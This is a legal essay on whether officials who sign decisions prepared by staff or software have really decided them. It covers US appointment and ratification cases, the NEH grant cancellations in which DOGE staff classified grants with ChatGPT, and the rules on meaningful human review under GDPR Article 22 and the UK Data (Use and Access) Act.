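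None of this establishes that Albathani's file went unread. The Board may have cleared its weakest appeals first, which would raise the rejection rate even with careful review. Giza (2018), in *The Dangers of "Streamlining" Immigration*, reports that 7 per cent of single-member decisions between 2004 and 2006 favoured the immigrant, but that figure has the same selection problem. Still, the pattern was a good reason to investigate further, and Albathani was poorly placed to do so because he had been deported and had only his own file.

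The First Circuit gave a second ground, which may be more damaging to claimants. It said that even if the member had skipped the review, the error was harmless because the record adequately supported the immigration judge's decision. But a court could overturn that judge's findings only if the evidence would compel any reasonable person to disagree. Board members had more freedom, and had sometimes rejected immigration judges' findings that an applicant was not credible. A member who read the file might therefore have reversed a decision that the court had to leave alone. By calling the missing review harmless because the decision passed the court's looser test, the First Circuit ignored the cases in which the review would have mattered most.

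Courts have had more success examining what an official did than how long the official spent. In *Smriko v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Third Circuit reviewed another one-line ruling, on whether refugees lose that status when they become permanent residents. The judges held that the Board member had acted arbitrarily by using the short procedure in breach of the Board's own rules. This approach works only when an agency has written criteria for using its short procedure and the file shows that a case did not meet them.

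### Ratification after the fact

Courts show the same reluctance in ratification cases, though one might expect them to examine the new signature closely because it has to make up for an earlier lack of authority, whether admitted or assumed.

The Federal Election Commission sued Legi-Tech, a company that copied the names of political donors from public disclosure reports and sold them. While the suit was pending, an appeals court held in another case that the Commission's structure was unconstitutional because two officers of Congress sat on it as non-voting members. The Commission removed them, ratified its earlier decisions and continued the suit. The trial judge dismissed it, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in 1996. According to the FEC's summary of *FEC v. Legi-Tech*, the appeals court thought it "virtually inconceivable" that the commissioners, most of whom had voted the first time, would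 decide differently if they started again. The court said it could not examine their internal deliberations, at least without a claim of actual bias, and would take the ratification "at face value".

*Advanced Disposal v. NLRB* (2016) set a higher standard in principle. The National Labor Relations Board had appointed a regional director when it had too few valid members to act, and he later oversaw a union election at a waste company. Once the Board had enough members, it ratified his appointment, and he then ratified his own earlier acts. The Third Circuit said that someone who ratifies a decision must have the authority to make it, must fully know what the decision was, and must give it a "detached and considered" affirmation. But the company had no evidence that the director had rubber-stamped his own work, so the court presumed that he had met the standard.

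In *Moose Jooce v. FDA* (2020), e-cigarette sellers challenged a rule issued by a career official at the Food and Drug Administration. During the litigation, Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, whom the Senate had confirmed, ratified the rule and said he had considered it carefully. The D.C. Circuit asked whether an official with the power to do so had independently evaluated the rule's merits, and held that Gottlieb's ratification cured any defect in the career official's appointment.

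| Case | What the court asked of the ratifying official | What satisfied it |
|---|---|---|
| *Legi-Tech* | A vote by a lawfully constituted Commission | The vote, at face value |
| *Advanced Disposal* | Authority, full knowledge and a detached, considered affirmation | The director's ratification, with no evidence against it |
| *Moose Jooce* | An independent evaluation of the merits | The Commissioner's written statement |

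The courts had practical reasons for stopping there. To test whether officials had merely rubber-stamped a decision, courts would have to question those officials about their thinking, which the 1941 *Morgan* decision discourages. A fresh decision would also very likely come out the same way. But if the outcome is already settled, the new signature supplies lawful authority without making the decision more accurate. An official who ratifies a decision during a lawsuit also has an obvious motive to affirm it.

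The Supreme Court was stricter in *Lucia*, the 2018 case on the SEC's judges. It ordered a new hearing before a different official, because someone who had already decided the case could hardly be expected to approach it as if he had not. Ratification, by contrast, can allow officials to approve their own earlier decisions. Perhaps the cases differ because *Legi-Tech* concerned an earlier stage, the decision to sue, and a court still had to decide whether the company had broken the law. In 1997 the trial court found that it had and fined it $20,000.

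### Approval by silence

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) went further, because the agency did not have to sign anything. Telecommunications carriers must contribute to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the contribution rate every quarter, relying on figures from a private body, the Universal Service Administrative Company.

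The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* describes the procedure. The company projects the fund's expenses for the coming quarter and adds up the revenues that carriers expect. The FCC publishes these figures and divides the expenses by the revenues to get the contribution rate. If, for example, expenses were $2 billion and revenues were $6 billion, carriers would have to pay a third of their relevant revenue. Most carriers pass the cost on to customers. The FCC may change the projections, but if it takes no action within fourteen days of publication, the projections and the resulting rate are "deemed approved by the Commission".

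Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had then given its power to a private company. The full Fifth Circuit ruled for the group in 2024. The law firm Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains that the judges held that the two transfers of power together violated the Constitution, even if neither did so separately. The majority was troubled that the company's figures could take effect without formal approval, and it saw no sign that the FCC had ever changed them in substance.

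The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote, "We hold that no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025). She reasoned that the FCC had kept the power to set the rate because the company was an adviser whose projections the FCC was free to accept or change. She also rejected the idea that two lawful delegations could combine into an unlawful one. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito (SCOTUSblog, *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research*).

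The decision extends the logic of *Arthrex* to work done outside the government. A decision can remain the agency's own if the agency keeps control over it, even if it takes effect through the agency's silence. But the company produced forecasts under a formula set by the FCC. It did not weigh evidence about anyone in particular, and no statute promised the carriers a hearing of the kind in *Morgan*. A housing department that treated each refusal as approved after fourteen days of silence could cite the case to argue that it had kept its authority. The case would help the department much less against a claimant with a statutory right to have an official consider her evidence.

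### Private regulators

Recent litigation has turned to private bodies that weigh evidence about particular people. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit corporation, disciplines American stockbrokers. *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026) describes how the SEC can review FINRA's decisions. A broker can appeal a sanction to the SEC, or the SEC can take up the case on its own initiative. The SEC may then "affirm, modify, or set aside" the result. An appeal does not automatically suspend the sanction, although the SEC can suspend it.

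The D.C. Circuit has treated the timing of this review as important. In 2024 it temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the expulsion. A later reversal might do little to help a firm that had already lost its business.

Most of the recent cases have not reached the question of how real the SEC's supervision is. In Black's case, a federal trial judge in North Carolina ruled in March 2026 that the court had no jurisdiction and left the claims to the Fourth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026). Another challenger lost in the Sixth Circuit in 2026, but the State Bar of Michigan's summary of *Smith v. United States Sec. & Exch. Comm’n* (2026) lists the issues as FINRA's jurisdiction over him, his failure to use the SEC's procedures first, and the right to a jury. A related suit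 about the PCAOB, the board that oversees company auditors, shows the regulators' position. The board's *Defendants Memorandum in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that SEC supervision would satisfy the Constitution even if the board were a private body.

In *Kielczewski v. SEC*, now before the D.C. Circuit, William Kielczewski is asking the court to overturn an SEC order that upheld FINRA's penalties against him. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that generally opposes regulation, filed a brief supporting him on 22 July 2026, when the court had not yet scheduled oral argument. The group argues that FINRA enforces federal law through hearing officers whom no constitutional officeholder appointed (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

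If the court accepts that claim, even careful review by the SEC might not save the penalties, just as its power of review did not save the ruling in *Lucia*. But the foundation must first persuade the court that FINRA's hearing officers exercise government power, and FINRA maintains that it is a private company. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Zac Morgan (2026), who represents the foundation in the FINRA case, makes the same objection to proposals for an industry body that would examine advanced AI models under a government agency that could veto its acts. No court has yet adopted his argument.

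### Ministers, officials and visa software

The government's lawyers in the 1936 *Morgan* case relied on an English precedent, *Local Government Board v. Arlidge* (1915), in which the House of Lords let a government board decide a housing appeal through its staff. Chief Justice Hughes held that *Arlidge* concerned a different sort of administrative action. British law still follows *Arlidge*, so a complaint that a minister merely signed a decision usually fails without any inquiry into whether it is true.

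The leading case is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory. A civil servant had ordered the requisition in the name of the responsible authority. Lord Greene, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, said that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all in person, so their officials may act for them without formal delegation. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. Like *Arthrex*, the principle ties responsibility to office, but it involves less pretence about who does the work, since nobody has to claim that the minister considered the case.

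Parliament can require a minister to decide personally, and in *R v Adams* (2020) the UK Supreme Court found that it had. Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, was held without trial in Northern Ireland from 1973 and twice tried to escape. A junior minister had signed his detention order, as the legislation allowed, but the legislation also made the order depend on the view of the Secretary of State, who had never considered the case. Lord Kerr held that the legislation treated making an order and signing it as separate acts, and that the seriousness of detention without trial supported requiring the Secretary of State to decide personally. Adams's detention had therefore been unlawful, and the court quashed his convictions for trying to escape from lawful custody.

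In Adams's case, the court looked behind the signature and found that the right person had not made the decision. But Adams learned of the problem only after the government released a 1974 legal opinion under its rules on old records, and he won more than 45 years after the order was made.

Canada's Federal Court considered a software-assisted decision in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An immigration officer had refused a work permit with the help of Chinook, a tool that displays application data and helps officers process large numbers of files. The applicant argued that artificial intelligence had really made the decision. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision. He said the use of AI was irrelevant because courts review whether a decision is fair and reasonable on the record.

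Judging a decision by its written reasons spares the court from inquiring into the officer's mind, and it protects applicants when the reasons are bad. The protection is much weaker when software helps to write the reasons, because an officer can then sign a sensible explanation without reading anything, and the applicant has no way to tell.

### Whether the restraint is justified

The strongest argument for judicial restraint is workload. A Board with a backlog of 56,000 appeals could not have gone to trial to defend the care it took over each one, and most of those who lost would have had a reason to ask for a trial. But a heavy workload also makes nominal review likely. Courts that excuse cursory review because an agency is busy remove one of the few pressures on the agency to hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases.

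Questioning officials about how they reached a decision can also discourage candid advice. In the 1941 *Morgan* case, one of the Secretary's officials had read the draft order and written a memorandum urging points in the agencies' favour. The agencies' lawyers made much of the Secretary's decision to disregard it. If lawyers could cross-examine officials about every such memorandum, staff would soon stop writing them, and the official who signs would hear fewer doubts. This is a good reason to protect advice and deliberation, but not to keep secret whether an official opened the file, since disclosing that reveals nothing about what anyone advised.

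The separation of powers is another reason for courts not to look behind an official's signature, because judges who supervise how an official thinks may end up running the department. But a court can respect an official's judgment without assuming that the official exercised any. Hughes based judicial deference on that assumption in 1936, and later cases have largely kept the deference while making the assumption almost impossible to test.

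This is hard on claimants, who need clear evidence that the official did not review the case. The official will not testify, the order may contain only one sentence, and statistics about other cases do not prove what happened in theirs. Australian judges have been more willing to draw conclusions from how much time the official had to read the material, as the Federal Court did with a minister's visa decisions in *Carrascalao*. American courts could move some way in that direction without making officials testify. They could ask an agency to state which documents the signer opened, or treat a proven pattern across thousands of cases as the systemic evidence that the First Circuit said would matter.

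Case-management software may make such evidence easier to find. The Justice Department could explain away the 50 decisions because their date was only the mailing date. A log showing that the housing clerk opened a file and approved the refusal eight seconds later is harder to explain away, if the claimant can obtain it. The clerk's department might still answer that he had studied the case beforehand on another screen, and under the presumption of regularity the claimant would probably have to prove otherwise.

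## Whether software can take the subordinate's place

Every subordinate in the officer cases was a person, such as a pension surgeon, a patent judge or a member of a health task force. If software takes the housing examiner's place, the power to reverse works much as before, because the department head can reopen a refusal before or after the letter goes out, whether a person or a program produced it. The powers to appoint and dismiss are harder to carry over, because software is not sworn into office and has no career to lose.

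How far the cases apply therefore depends on the software's legal status. A lawyer could describe it as a tool an official uses, a delegate that acts in an official's name, or the real holder of the power to decide.

### Tool, delegate or officer

If software is a tool, its output is the act of whoever uses it, just as a sum done on a calculator is the accountant's sum. The software needs no appointment because it holds no legal power, but its user must have the power to make the decision and must answer for any mistake the tool introduces. This helps the woman whose claim the department refused, since the department cannot blame the program for counting her back pay as monthly income.

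It is less clear which person in the department is the user. A clerk approved the refusal, an engineer may have set how the program counts income, a manager bought the program, and the department head's name is on the letter. A claimant who says the department broke the law does not have to identify which of them was the user. But if the statute gives the decision to a particular official, it matters a great deal who made it.

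The description also fits some software better than others. Whoever wrote an income limit into the rules has already decided every case a program settles by applying it. But if a clerk asks a language model whether a file shows "hardship", which nobody has defined, he leaves part of the judgment to the model. He should still answer for the result, but it is a stretch to say that he made a judgment he couldn't have described beforehand.

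Some legal scholars argue that a person who acts in an officer's name and under the officer's direction needs no separate appointment, because the power stays with the officer and the delegate is only an agent. British civil servants act for ministers on a similar basis under *Carltona*. If the argument extends to software, the department head could delegate refusals to a program as readily as to a clerk, provided the statute allows delegation and the head can take the power back.

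Treating a program as a delegate raises problems. A human delegate can ask what an unclear instruction means, refuse an unlawful one and explain the decision afterwards. A program has no legal duties, and nobody can call it as a witness. The wording of the statute may matter more. If the legislature let the head delegate to "any officer or employee of the department", a program would not qualify. The head would have to argue that the clerk is the delegate and the program is the clerk's tool, and a court would then have to decide whether the clerk had done anything.

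The agency argument needs a limit even when the delegate is a person. If acting in someone else's name were enough to avoid the Appointments Clause, a government agency could avoid it by signing its letters in an officer's name. Anyone who makes the argument must therefore require that the officer actually direct the delegate.

The remaining description depends on where the decision is made, regardless of whose name is on the letter. If clerks approve whatever the program proposes, its output determines who receives public money. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court treated some decisions on eligibility for public funds as work for properly appointed officers, and nobody appointed the program. But a court is unlikely to hold that the program is an officer without a valid appointment, because a program holds no office and cannot take the oath that the Constitution requires of officers.

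The argument is stronger when applied to the people who chose the system, wrote its instructions and set its thresholds. If the official who signs does not decide, these people may be the real decision-makers. A court can sensibly ask whether they had the power to decide thousands of claims. If they work for a contractor, the answer may depend on the rules about private delegation, which require the agency to keep control of the result.

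The validity of a decision and the remedy for a defective one depend on whether the law treats the software as a tool, a delegate or an officer. A tool's output is valid if its user had authority, while a delegate's decision is valid if the statute allowed the delegation. If an officer exercised significant authority without a proper appointment, the claimant might be entitled to a fresh decision by somebody else, as in *Lucia v. SEC*.

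### The humanities grants case

Some of this arose in an actual case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which a federal trial court in New York decided on 7 May 2026. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and public programmes. Congress gave its grant-making power to a chairperson, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The chairperson must normally wait for an advisory council's recommendation before deciding an application. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 existing grants worth over $100 million.

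According to Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the main actors were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created by executive order to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government before or had any experience awarding grants.

NEH staff had already rated grants made since January 2021 by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration opposed. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unrelated. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither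 he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Some of the results were strange. ChatGPT output "yes" for a plan to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the ground that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It output "yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans but "no" for a project with veterans in West Texas, on the ground that it "focuses on veterans".

Fox copied the explanations into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. McDonald did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT, and later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that cancelling a grant was not justified where the stated rationale showed no connection with DEI. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted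 the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

### Who decided, and whose classifications they were

McMahon held that DOGE had no lawful authority to end the grants. Congress had given it no power over them, and the executive orders the government relied on made DOGE only an adviser to agency heads. In any case, an executive order could not create a power that Congress had withheld.

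The government responded that McDonald had made the decisions. He testified that he "was the final decider", but could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "simply a fig leaf" and found that DOGE had controlled the lists, overruled his objections and sent the notices.

This part of the ruling concerns who made the decision, and it would have been the same if Fox had sorted the grants by hand. It would have been much harder to reach if McDonald had put the question to ChatGPT himself and acted on the answers, since Congress gave the power over grants to the office he was filling. He might still have lost, because McMahon also read the statute as giving nobody a general power to revoke grants because they disagree with the subject.

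The software mattered more to her separate rulings on constitutional rights. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the views it associated with them and because the previous administration had awarded them. She also held that it had denied equal protection by cancelling grants on the basis of race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own.

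McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with the output. She wrote that when officials adopt such output in official action, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Here she treated the software as a tool, and her reasoning would apply equally to a properly appointed chair who used it.

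Rubber-stamping can make a government liable for a decision without giving the decision lawful authority. The rule that any output an agency adopts is its own prevents the government from disowning a classification, but it does not establish that the right official considered the case. An agency therefore cannot rely on that rule alone to answer a complaint that a machine made the decision. In McMahon's reasoning, Fox's failure to check the output was a reason to hold the government responsible for it. McDonald's lack of any real choice, by contrast, was a reason to find that he had not decided.

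The delegate argument requires the subordinate to act on the superior's instructions. The notices went out in McDonald's name and with his permission, but Fox and Cavanaugh were telling him what would happen rather than taking instructions from him.

The ruling is harder to reconcile with *Arthrex*, in which the Director's formal power to reverse a decision was enough. McDonald formally had full power over the grants, and he could have refused to lend his name. Someone who thinks the power to review is sufficient could say he was answerable for whatever he let through. McMahon looked instead at who had control in practice. Days before the cancellations, Fox had claimed "pressure from the top" and told McDonald to "let us know if you're no longer interested". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure.

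The two cases can be reconciled because in *Arthrex* nobody claimed that outsiders were making the Director's decisions for him. The NEH ruling suggests that such a power counts only if its holder is actually free to use it. It offers little basis for challenging a housing department head who is free to reopen any refusal but never does. In NEH's ordinary process, chairs accepted the advisory council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time because they trusted the expert reviews behind them, and McMahon did not fault this.

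McMahon could examine how the decision behind the signature was made because the plaintiffs had evidence that claimants rarely get. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. After she ordered a fuller record, it produced about 3,700 more, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh under oath. Before she had this evidence, she had thought the challenge to DOGE's authority was unlikely to succeed. The 1941 *Morgan* decision discourages questioning officials about how they reached a decision, but she relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that allowed a court to go beyond the official record when the record did not reflect how the agency had really decided.

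### What remains undecided

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately. This is one trial judge's ruling, open to appeal and not binding on other courts. Her jurisdiction is an obvious ground for appeal, because the Supreme Court suggested in two emergency orders in 2025 that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. She reasoned that those orders did not cover claims based on the Constitution or on a lack of statutory authority.

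She did not rule under the Appointments Clause, so she did not decide whether Fox had to be appointed as an officer or whether software could hold an officer's power. The Supreme Court's officer cases do not answer the question about software either. They also leave open whether a statute that lets an official delegate to staff lets her delegate to a program, whether an official required by statute to "decide" does so when she adopts a program's output unread, and whether the power to switch a system off counts as the kind of control that courts have found in the power to dismiss.

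### Dismissing a person and switching off a system

The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) begins by endorsing the President's complaint that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. It observes that his administration has responded partly by automating its work.

Software has no civil service protection, so the department head can stop using it without giving a reason or holding a hearing. Calling software "unfireable" is therefore legally inaccurate. The dispute over at-will removal that the Supreme Court settled for agency heads in *Slaughter* does not arise for software.

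The word "unfireable" describes practice better. If the housing department lets most of its examiners go once the software is running, a head who loses confidence in the program can switch it off in an afternoon, but too few examiners will be left to process the claims. The word could also refer to blame. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, there is no examiner to discipline, the clerk approved what he was given, and the supplier's engineers do not work for the department. The sensible response is to hold responsible the people who chose the system and kept it running, and they can be dismissed.

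| What the head does | What changes | What may get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses an examiner | That examiner's future cases go to someone else | Job protection, and the time it takes to train a successor |
| Switches the system off | Every future case needs another decision-maker | Too few staff left to do the work |
| Retrains the system or rewrites its instructions | The system treats some future cases differently | Side effects in other cases, and reliance on the supplier for the change |
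| Replaces the system | Known errors may go, and new ones may come in | The contract, the cost and the transfer of records |

None of these steps undoes a refusal already made, and they affect future decisions in different ways. The possibility of dismissal may make an examiner more careful, or more anxious to please, but it has no such effect on a program. When an engineer changes how the program treats back pay, the change applies to every later claim, even if it is wrong, whereas a manager with twenty examiners has to make sure that each of them has understood a correction. For software, then, the nearest thing to supervising a subordinate is the power to change how the system works and to test the change. An official who can only turn the system on or off has much less control.

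That power may lie with the supplier. A company that provides a model as an online service can alter it, restrict its use or withdraw it. An update could change which claims the department refuses without any official ordering it. The department head might have less control over the system than over a civil servant with job protection.

A department that runs its own copy of a model avoids much of this. But it also removes a possible check, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) points out in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. DOGE used Meta's Llama model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign. Because Llama is open source, he says, Meta cannot refuse this use.

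### More control than staff allow

Rozenshtein's main argument is that AI could give a president more control over the executive branch than any president has had, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that it makes the bureaucracy unfireable. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory, which starts from the same premise as *Slaughter*, have fought mainly over the power to dismiss officials, but he thinks the real limit on presidential control was always practical. One person cannot follow what nearly three million employees are doing, and staff can delay an instruction, misread it, quietly resist it or never learn what the president wants.

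Rozenshtein describes how AI might remove that limit. The government could extend the sorting of email replies to every memo and message, looking for disloyalty or dissent. It could train a model on the President's speeches, orders and social media posts, and use it to check each recommendation against his likely wishes. The model could then supply a presidential "opinion" on matters he had never considered, such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. Rozenshtein estimates that past presidents could attend to perhaps 20 or 30 issues. To keep the model accurate, staff would occasionally show the President a few of its decisions and ask whether he agreed.

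This would be nominal review of the whole executive branch. A president who checked a small sample would arguably be doing more than *Arthrex* requires. The Supreme Court has said that the President should oversee the executive branch because the entire nation elects him. Rozenshtein asks what, if that is so, is wrong with a system that copies the President's preferences into millions of decisions. He considers this the absurd but logical conclusion of the unitary executive theory, and a reason to reconsider the theory.

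The Court's own account of accountability counts against letting a model apply a president's supposed wishes. If he has never thought about organic labels, the model has no preference to copy. It can only predict one, and he can disown the prediction if the result proves unpopular. Such a model would allow the kind of hidden influence that Roberts condemned in *Arthrex*.

Under the NEH ruling, an executive order cannot move the power over grants from the chairperson to DOGE, so it presumably cannot move that power to a model of the President's opinions either. But it would be easier, especially since *Slaughter*, for a president to dismiss an official who objects and find one who will gladly adopt whatever the model proposes. The official who legally holds the power would then be signing freely, and a challenger could no longer rely on McMahon's finding that outsiders had taken the decision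 from the official, though her rulings on free speech and equal protection would still apply.

Rozenshtein is describing a possible future, and sorting replies to an email is very different from deciding permits. He is less confident about remedies than about the danger. He says Congress could require a human in the loop for critical decisions, but that this might become "mere rubber-stamping".

He suggests that civil servants' slowness and independence, which supporters of the unitary theory treat as a defect, may be a protection. The NEH case supports him. McDonald's email to Fox was among the strongest evidence that DOGE had made the decisions, and two NEH officials had told grantees in writing that DOGE had cancelled their awards. Software would not have objected or written to the grantees. But ChatGPT's explanations also became evidence, because they stated grounds that an official acting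 on a hunch might never have written down. A department that replaced its examiners with software would lose their objections, and it would have a record of the stated grounds only if it saved the output.

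## The view that the human must really decide

The notices cancelling humanities grants carried McDonald's name, but Judge McMahon held that he had not decided which grants to cancel, because outsiders had overruled him. On a stricter view, even if McDonald had been free to choose, the decision would not have been his if he had signed off on the whole list without reading it.

On this view, a legislature gives a decision to a person instead of writing a formula because it wants that person's judgment. A law that lets an officer grant a housing allowance when "satisfied" that the claimant needs it requires the officer to form a judgment, and a signature is only evidence that the officer formed one. A university examiner who signs a mark sheet without reading the papers has issued marks but has not examined anyone, and a student who failed could fairly ask for somebody to mark her paper. Likewise,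 if the officer only signed, the department still owes the claimant a decision.

Judgment also gives the claimant a chance to be heard, which an unused power of reversal does not. If she writes to explain that one large payment was back pay, her letter can help only if it reaches someone who might change his mind after reading it. An official who had no reasons when he signed the decision can only make some up when a court or legislature later asks for them.

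The view that the human must really decide does not require the department head to read every file, because a minister or head can answer for a decision that a subordinate has properly considered, as in *Carltona*. It does rule out decisions where nobody considered the case. The view has little force where a fixed rule has already settled the case, but applying fixed rules often involves judgment. For example, someone must judge whether a single back payment counts as monthly income, and the housing software got this wrong.

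American courts came closest to this view in the first *Morgan* case, but only where a statute required a hearing. European data protection law applies a similar rule to almost any organisation that uses software to make decisions about people.

### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain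 suitable safeguards.

For a housing department, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most. Article 22 allows the department to run a fully automated benefits system only if a law authorises it.

Much then depends on the word "solely", which had long worried lawyers, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers. In their joint *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), the EU's data protection authorities rejected the reading that any human act, even the clerk's eight-second click, takes a decision outside Article 22. They said that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that a person who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and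 should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, however, and they left open what happens when the software and the human belong to different organisations.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan and supplies this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

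The CJEU held that Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the effects, the CJEU relied on the finding of the referring court, the administrative court in Wiesbaden, that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Because the score played "a determining role", producing it was itself a decision under Article 22. The CJEU also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

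The court was worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the article would not have covered SCHUFA, whose role was only preparatory. OQ would also have had no way to get an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would generally not have had the information.

Suppose the housing department buys fraud scores from a contractor, and its clerks refuse nearly every claimant with a high score. Before *SCHUFA*, the contractor could say that it only gave advice, and the department could say that a clerk decided. Now the contractor's score is probably an automated decision that needs a law to authorise it, and a clerk's later sign-off does not remove that need. The CJEU based its result on how far the outcome depended on the score, without asking how carefully bank staff read loan applications.

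That closes one way around the rule, but the CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. A bank that departs from the score in one case out of five could be inside or outside the rule. A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of what lenders do. The court also tied its reasoning about circumvention to a situation with three parties. When a department's own software makes the proposal and its own clerk signs, there may be no separate decision for the rule to cover, and the question is again whether the clerk's involvement is only a token one.

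Dependence on a score is also different from a lack of judgment. A loan officer might study every file and still agree with a good score almost every time. A department could reduce its dependence by telling clerks to reverse one in ten refusals at random, but no claimant would get more consideration as a result.

The ruling also did not settle whether SCHUFA could go on scoring people. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring was a valid authorisation, and the CJEU sent the case back for that court to decide, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

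### The British definition

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation, the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with four new articles. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They define a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rule against token review, which EU regulators had only put in guidelines, is therefore now in the UK statute.

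But Parliament also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. In the EU, a significant decision that nobody meaningfully reviewed is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, data protection law now generally permits it, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, if the organisation informs the person, lets her make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention. The housing claimant would therefore have a right to get a person to consider her case after the refusal. That is worth having, but she would have to ask for it, and the refusal would already be in force. (The statute that created the allowance might still require an officer to decide, whatever data protection law permits.)

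The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) must be active and not "just a token gesture". It lists five factors and says the list is not exhaustive.

| What the reviewer should do or have | The housing clerk |
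|---|---|
| Assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | He acts before the letter goes out, but eight seconds leaves no time to assess anything |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, since nothing goes out without his approval |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Yes on paper, though two hundred files a day discourage him from using it |
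| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Doubtful, unless somebody has told him how the program counts back pay |
| Take into account the relevant data and factors | No, because he did not look at the payslips |

The clerk has the formal powers but does not use them on the facts of the case, so his review would almost certainly fail. The ICO says that reviewers should apply the factors every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

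The most important requirement may be timing. The ICO says that human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. It gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has staff look at a case only if the customer complains, which it does not consider meaningful involvement. By the same standard, the housing department head's power to reopen any refusal would not count either. In *Arthrex*, a power of later review was enough to make the Director responsible for rulings he never read. The two rules are compatible because *Arthrex* concerns who is responsible for a decision, while the ICO's rule concerns whether a person made it, so an official's responsibility for a decision does not show that a person made it.

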